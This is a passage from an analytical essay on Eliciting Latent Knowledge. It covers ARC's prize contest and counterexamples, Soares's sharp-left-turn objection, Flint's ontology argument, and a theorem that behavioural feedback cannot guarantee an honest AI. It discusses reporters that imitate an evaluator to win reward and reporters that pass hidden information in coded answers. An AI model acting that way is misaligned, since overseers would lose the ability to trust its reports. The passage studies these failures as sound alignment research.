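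Bengio and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such predictors are very rare among possible predictors, and that training doesn't directly encourage any of them. This argument is a promising answer to the risk of a scheming predictor, but it doesn't cover harm from honest errors caused by too little data or computing power. The first stage also exists only as a list of requirements, with no finished algorithm.

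The argument from rarity is less reassuring about a predictor that imitates human judgement without any aim of its own. Such a predictor would underestimate danger whenever people couldn't see it, and it would do so by following one simple rule rather than through many separate coincidences. Training might also fail to rule it out. The network could treat "the diamond is in the vault" as meaning that the diamond is there, or as meaning that a thorough inspector would conclude that it is. Call these readings A and B. If they make the recorded data equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

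P(A | data) / P(B | data) = P(A) / P(B).

The predictor's choice between the readings depends on the assumptions it started with, however much of this data it sees. Bengio and colleagues recognise that wording alone doesn't determine what a statement means, and want the wider pattern of evidence to do so. That could work for many statements, because a sentence about a diamond has to fit with everything else the predictor believes about theft, light and stone. It is least certain to work for a fake that no inspector could detect, where the two readings give opposite answers. If developers could guarantee the literal reading there too, they would have solved ELK for predictors of this kind rather than avoided it.

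## Whether ELK isolates the hard part of alignment

ARC describes ELK as a much narrower problem than alignment, but also as a good candidate for the part that makes alignment hard. Both can be true, just as inventing the vaccine can be the hard part of a vaccination campaign that also needs nurses, needles and refrigerators. ARC's view would be wrong if the problems ELK leaves out were just as hard, or if researchers had to solve them before solving ELK.

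### The problems ELK leaves out

A solution to ELK would leave several problems open besides the complexity of human values and the incentives of powerful optimisers. It wouldn't explain how to make an AI corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. It wouldn't limit how hard an AI searches for the highest-scoring plan, which is called mild optimisation. It also wouldn't settle which decision theory an AI should follow, which matters most when other agents can predict or copy its choices.

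The vault's owner can avoid most of these problems if she only wants to veto plans. She doesn't need a theory of human values to know that she wants to keep her diamond. Corrigibility partly becomes a factual question, since she can ask whether she will still be able to switch the system off tomorrow and reject the plan if the answer is no. This works as long as the system acts only through plans she has approved, but it wouldn't make an independent agent accept correction.

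Mild optimisation matters again if the reporter is imperfect. In the earlier search over a million plans, 100 of them fakes, a reporter that missed 1% of fakes left a 63% chance that the highest-scoring plan to pass was a fake. Suppose the system instead picks at random from the best-scoring 1% of plans that pass. That group contains about 10,000 plans and, on average, one fake, so the risk is about 1 in 10,000. The owner gives up the best plan but no longer needs a perfect reporter. Mild optimisation could therefore provide some of the safety that ARC seeks from a worst-case guarantee, so requiring that guarantee makes ELK harder than it would be for an owner willing to search less.

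Questions about human values and decision theory come up again when people use honest answers to define a goal for a powerful AI. ARC's delegation procedure passes questions about values to future people, but someone still has to decide how to combine their views. ARC's remedy for subtle manipulation also requires predicting what other agents would have done in different circumstances. Some of those agents may be copies of the AI, which raises the decision-theoretic question of what the AI should assume about its copies when it considers acting differently.

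ELK is therefore fairly self-contained if people use it to veto plans, but much less so in ARC's plan for outer alignment.

### Why ARC asks for a method that always works

Christiano and colleagues test proposals against simple, imaginary predictors. Their usual example is a Bayes net, a set of variables connected by arrows that show what depends on what. For instance, a robbery affects the diamond's location, which affects the camera image. Real neural networks are much messier and may use shortcuts, or different models for different situations. ARC still rejects a training method if it would fail on a predictor that is a Bayes net, however unlikely such a predictor is.

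ARC replies that a messy predictor would probably do some reasoning of this kind among other things, so a solution would have to handle it anyway. It would also be odd for a method to work on realistic predictors but fail on such a simple one. If anything, ARC expects that messiness to make honest reporting harder.

This is a good reason to try simple cases first, but a weaker reason to discard every method that fails one. A method might rely on some regularity that trained networks share and imaginary ones lack. For example, the probes that recovered correct answers from the "Bob" models worked best on the networks' middle layers. A network might not represent the truth there, but the method would still be useful to developers if real networks usually did.

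ARC also has practical reasons for its standard. Researchers can test many ideas on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment, and aiming for a method that always works leaves far fewer ideas worth considering. In 2021, ARC thought models were too weak to show some of the problems it cared about, and worried there might be little time between experiments becoming easy and solutions becoming urgent. The argument about weak models is less convincing now, because recent work on lie detectors has reproduced a small version of the two-reporter problem in real networks.

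Many machine learning researchers told ARC that theoretical work on alignment lacks good feedback and is only weakly connected to the risks. Christiano and colleagues share many of these concerns, but reply that a precise counterexample provides feedback because it shows that a proposal fails and avoids a long argument about what counts as failure. They also consider an idea to have failed if nobody can make it precise.

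### Christiano's odds and the prize contest

In the report, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%. He also gave a 25% chance of major progress within a year, enough to change ARC's picture of the problem qualitatively. The report notes that its authors disagreed about these estimates.

ARC had some reason for optimism. Its researchers first thought the core difficulty was finding any loss function that favored the direct translator over the human simulator. By the time they wrote the report, several techniques seemed to handle the simplest version of this problem, and it was no longer clear whether the difficulty was fundamental or just a lot of technical problems. They hoped that by the end of 2022 they would either be closer to a solution or have a clear sense of why the problem was hard.

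In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new proposals. It received 197 and awarded $274,000 through 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. A proposal could win a prize without solving ELK if it overcame every counterexample ARC had already listed. ARC then published new counterexamples to the main kinds of proposal.

One prize-winning idea starts with a robber who puts a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the diamond in its room. He raises the screen faster on each attempt, until on the tenth it goes up entirely between two frames. A person watching would notice the first nine attempts but miss the tenth. A human simulator would therefore change its answer at the tenth attempt, while a direct translator would answer much as before, because hardly anything has changed in the room. This suggests penalising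 reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state changes only slightly.

ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" to a sentence changes the predictor's internal state only slightly, but the new sentence may describe a completely different world. The direct translator's answers would then change sharply too, perhaps more than the human simulator's.

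The most popular idea among the prize-winners was to reward a reporter for answers that were useful to a second AI. This should favour the direct translator, because true information about the room is useful. But a reporter could also pass information in code. It could use its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, to convey information about something else. ARC thought that developers could easily rule out questions as irrelevant as that one, but that more natural-looking questions could still allow the same trick.

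ARC said that several entries contained ideas or counterexamples new to it, but that most explored approaches it had already considered. It had underestimated how much the proposals would converge.

This convergence suggests that ARC had described the problem clearly and already found most of the obvious approaches. It also makes an easy solution slightly less likely, but only slightly, because the contest lasted two months and the entrants all started from the same report. They may have had similar ideas partly because they all used ARC's framing. In 2026, Friedl and colleagues still hoped their work would inspire formal proposals for a solution.

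### What if the AI suddenly becomes much more capable?

In July 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that ELK and most other alignment proposals miss the hard part. He expects a "sharp left turn", when an AI's capabilities begin to generalise to many new domains but its alignment doesn't. He compares this to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured genes that spread, but people invented birth control once they became capable enough.

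Soares imagines developers training a reporter alongside an increasingly capable AI. Another system uses the reporter's answers to find bad behaviour, so that further training can remove it. He warns that his understanding of the proposals he discusses is probably wrong in important ways, but he sees several problems with this one.

An AI might gain new abilities through its own thinking rather than through gradient descent, just as much of what people can do today comes from culture and textbooks rather than genes. Developers might then be unable to remove bad behaviour quickly by training.

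The AI's concepts might also change too fast for the reporter to keep up. Soares compares this to scanning the brains of mammals as they evolve. Researchers might learn to decode the visual cortex and keep their tools working through the evolution of primates, but then find those tools of little use when one species invents language and starts to think about topology.

If the reporter does keep up, it must be very capable itself, and developers would need a reason to think its reports were still accurate. Soares believes that making a highly capable AI reliably tell the truth would be as big an advance as making one reliably maximise the amount of diamond in the universe. In practice he expects it to be harder, because "truth" is harder to define than "diamond". Developers would then still have to make the AI corrigible.

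Christiano replied in the comments that the worry about changing concepts seemed to be only a worry that people might not be able to solve ELK. ARC usually thinks about a single step of gradient descent, and asks how to find a good reporter after the step if there was a good one before it. He also rejected the picture of the reporter as a separate AI trying to decode an alien mind. He wanted a concrete account of what the AI might be computing, why that computation would keep tracking reality in unfamiliar situations, and why the reporter wouldn't keep tracking it too.

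Christiano took the possibility of other sources of capability more seriously. An AI might search internally for good policies, or habits of thought might compete inside it until the ones best at gaining influence took over. It might also choose how to think, or run new algorithms that bring their own risks. He considered some of these real problems, but none a deal-breaker. Aligning an internal search seemed to him much like aligning gradient descent, except that developers could influence it only indirectly. An AI that was already aligned would try to choose new ways of thinking that kept it aligned, although it might fail.

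Another comment, written from ARC's side, instead described ELK as an ingredient in outer alignment and the sharp left turn as roughly an inner alignment problem, which ELK isn't meant to solve.

One critic in the discussion thought ARC's method assumes that describing the problem concretely isn't itself the hard part. Christiano answered with a story about a cryptographer trying to stop attackers from intercepting messages. In the story, a sceptic objects that the real difficulty is that security is hard, and that the cryptographer is ignoring unknown dangers. Christiano thinks people discover the deeper pattern, if there is one, by working on particular attacks.

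Christiano is right about changing concepts, almost by definition. A worst-case solution has to work however the AI thinks, so a reporter that fails when the AI's concepts change doesn't solve ELK. But this makes ELK harder, because solving it then includes much of what Soares considers the hard part of alignment. ARC has made alignment easier only if the cases it can write down resemble those that would arise after the kind of change Soares describes. Neither side had much evidence about whether they do. Soares relied mainly on the analogy with evolution, and Christiano on the fact that he couldn't think of a specific case that looked hopeless.

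Part of Soares's worry about gradient descent would remain even if somebody solved ELK. Suppose the vault's AI, while reading engineering manuals, develops a clever way to steal diamonds. If the reporter is still honest, the owner can reject the plan even if developers can't train the AI to stop proposing others like it. But developers who wanted an AI they could trust without checking every plan would need some way to correct it.

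### Would a solution be too powerful?

Alex Flint and his co-authors took the opposite approach in *Implications of automated ontology identification* (2022). They supposed that the translation problem had been solved and asked what else the solution would make possible. They suspected that it would make too much possible for such a solution to exist.

Their argument uses questions with "yes" or "no" answers. C is the set of cases in which a question has an objective answer, and E is a smaller set of easy cases that people can answer perfectly. Given correct answers from E, a solution must produce a reporter that meets two requirements:

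- Safety: the reporter never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no". It may answer "no" when the true answer is "yes".
- Generalisation: the reporter answers "yes" in at least one case outside E.

If the reporter is safe, its "yes" outside E must be correct. Developers can therefore add this case to the easy set and train a new predictor and reporter on the larger set, which gives them at least one more correct answer. As they repeat this, the easy set keeps growing:

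E₀ ⊂ E₁ ⊂ E₂ ⊂ … ⊆ C.

Flint and his co-authors assume that developers can always find a predictor whose internal calculations contain something simple that a better reporter could use. If so, the process can stop only when the easy set includes all of C. They didn't prove that the set would ever grow that large, and they found no formal contradiction.

They find this result suspicious because applying a concept to a new kind of case often depends on what people want the concept for. Flint describes a paragliding event that distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. When a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence, the organisers could reasonably have put this pilot in either group, and they chose according to their goals. A reporter that could extend human concepts correctly to every unfamiliar case would therefore seem to need a detailed understanding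 of human values. But its training data contained only answers to objective questions, so it is unclear where that understanding would have come from.

### Do many small steps get very far?

Critics questioned the repeated steps. One commenter on *Implications of automated ontology identification* discussed the post's example of a classifier that decides whether Hungarian essays are about astrology. The commenter argued that a trivial improvement is to remove one blank space from the end of an essay and try again. Each repetition lets the classifier handle a few more essays that are too long only because of trailing spaces, but this could go on forever without helping with any essay that was difficult to understand.

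Flint accepted that the argument may need a stronger requirement, such as each round solving a certain percentage of the remaining cases. If each round solved 10%, only about 1% would remain after 44 rounds. But if each round also had an independent 1% chance of adding a false "yes" to the training data, the chance of completing all 44 rounds without such a mistake would be only about 64%. The argument therefore depends on a near-perfect safety guarantee, which is what ARC asks for.

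Others objected that repetition can't create information that wasn't in the original data. Flint agreed, but pointed out that the original data might already contain enough to settle the harder cases, with each round working out a little more of what that data implies. He shared the intuition that the process shouldn't work, but argued that the two requirements seem to imply that it would, which is a reason to doubt that any method can meet them.

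### Leaving some cases unanswered

The most direct reply to Flint is that a reporter doesn't need to answer every question. If a plan takes the diamond apart and reassembles it atom by atom, the reporter could flag that it is ambiguous whether this is still the same diamond. The planner could then look for a plan that clearly keeps the diamond safe. Another commenter argued that the post had changed its meaning of C, which at first excluded ambiguous cases, whereas the puzzle about values arises only if C includes them.

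Flint answered that a reporter needs to understand people's values to know when to stop. He gave the example of a robot surgeon that turns a dog into its mirror image. The dog's organs all work, but its molecules are mirrored too, so it can't digest any food on Earth and will starve. An owner who has never heard of this problem might ask only whether the dog is healthy. Mirroring the dog is fatal, although turning it around is harmless and mirroring a diamond does no harm its owner would care about. Flint thinks a reporter would have to know what people value in dogs and diamonds to treat these cases differently.

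But a cautious reporter wouldn't have to treat the dog and the diamond differently. It could report that something unusual had been done to each, and leave both owners to ask more questions or reject the plan. The diamond's owner might then reject a good plan, but the dog's owner wouldn't lose the dog. This is close to ARC's requirement for narrow elicitation, which only has to distinguish ordinary causal histories from the alternatives.

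But nearly every useful plan does something unusual. The dog's owner asked for surgery, so she expects changes to the dog's body, and a reporter that flagged every change would be no help. To flag only the changes that matter, the reporter would need some information about what she wants. Flint's argument therefore suggests that the complexity of human values is harder to set aside than ARC's description implies, especially for an owner who wants to approve bold plans. The argument doesn't show that ELK is impossible.

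### Training a weather reporter to be honest

Flint's group had only a suspicion, but Friedl and colleagues have a formal result. They illustrate it with an AI that answers questions about the weather using reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. A variable is observable to an agent if the agent has direct access to it when making a decision, and latent otherwise. The developers see the same reports as the AI, and no instrument measures sunshine, so sunshine is latent for both. But sunshine affects the temperature, so the AI may be able to infer it. ELK is about variables that are latent for the people asking the questions, whether the AI observes them directly or is just better at inferring them.

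An honest answer here is the one the AI considers most likely, so if it thinks there is a 70% chance of sunshine, "sunny" is honest even if the day turns out overcast. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and true answers coincide if an AI is capable enough and has enough information to guess correctly. Rewarding true answers therefore seems like a promising way to get an honest AI.

They also assume that the AI is "robustly capable", meaning that it acts optimally, as measured by its reward, however the circumstances change. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always shows no wind, while the developers check the AI's answers against a different weather station. Once a robustly capable AI learned about the fault, it would stop repeating the gauge's reading and instead estimate the wind from the other measurements, or from how windy it usually is.

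The proof has four main steps.

1. The evaluator can't observe sunshine, so it rewards the answer that it considers most likely given what it can observe. If Y is whether the sun was shining, the AI gets a reward of 1 for answering with the y that maximises P(Y = y | what the evaluator observes), and 0 for any other answer.

2. Suppose the evaluator's best guess is correct in every training situation. A capable honest AI then always gets the full reward, because its answers are true. An AI that simulates the evaluator also gets the full reward, because its answers match the evaluator's guesses.

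3. Suppose there is at least one situation outside training in which the evaluator is wrong. For example, wildfire smoke might block the sun on a hot, dry day. The evaluator assumes that it was sunny, but the AI has learned to recognise smoke from the way the temperature rises. The honest AI answers "not sunny", and the simulator answers "sunny".

4. A training method that is indifferent between AIs that perform optimally in training has no reason to choose the honest one. It may therefore produce the simulator.

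Friedl and colleagues conclude that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest AI, even if the feedback is perfect during training.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out only being certain that an AI is honest from its behaviour alone. It would still hold if 999 in 1,000 training runs produced an honest AI. Developers might accept those odds, although they couldn't tell from an AI's answers in training whether theirs was the dishonest one. Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to systems that aren't agents, such as Scientist AI. But the safety case for Scientist AI is that dangerous predictors are very unlikely, and a theorem about what is possible doesn't contradict that.

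The formal theorem is also narrower than the conclusion about behaviour, because it covers only methods that are indifferent between optimal AIs. Gradient descent may not be indifferent, even if developers reward only answers, because it reaches some networks more easily than others. The hope that honesty on easy questions will carry over to hard ones depends on this tendency favouring honest networks. The theorem doesn't refute that hope, but it means that anyone who relies on it needs evidence about how real networks learn.

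The theorem also doesn't apply to methods that look inside the network if they favour one optimal AI over another, though that doesn't mean such methods work. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to provide feedback.

The theorem therefore counts against one approach to ELK, which is to reward good answers and leave the choice between equally successful AIs to chance. ARC had rejected this approach in 2021 for much the same reason. The theorem doesn't count against ELK as a goal, because the proof includes an honest AI that performs perfectly in training, but developers lack a way to make sure they get that AI.

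The proof also applies beyond honesty. Friedl and colleagues first prove a more general result, that if a training environment fits two very different goals equally well, a training method that favors neither may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere. The agent that ran past the coin in CoinRun is an example. The theorem about ELK is a special case, so it establishes a difficulty that ELK shares with inner alignment. It doesn't cover the more distinctive difficulty of translating between human and machine concepts, though Friedl and colleagues do ask what would count as an honest answer to a question about something that doesn't exist in the AI's model of the world.
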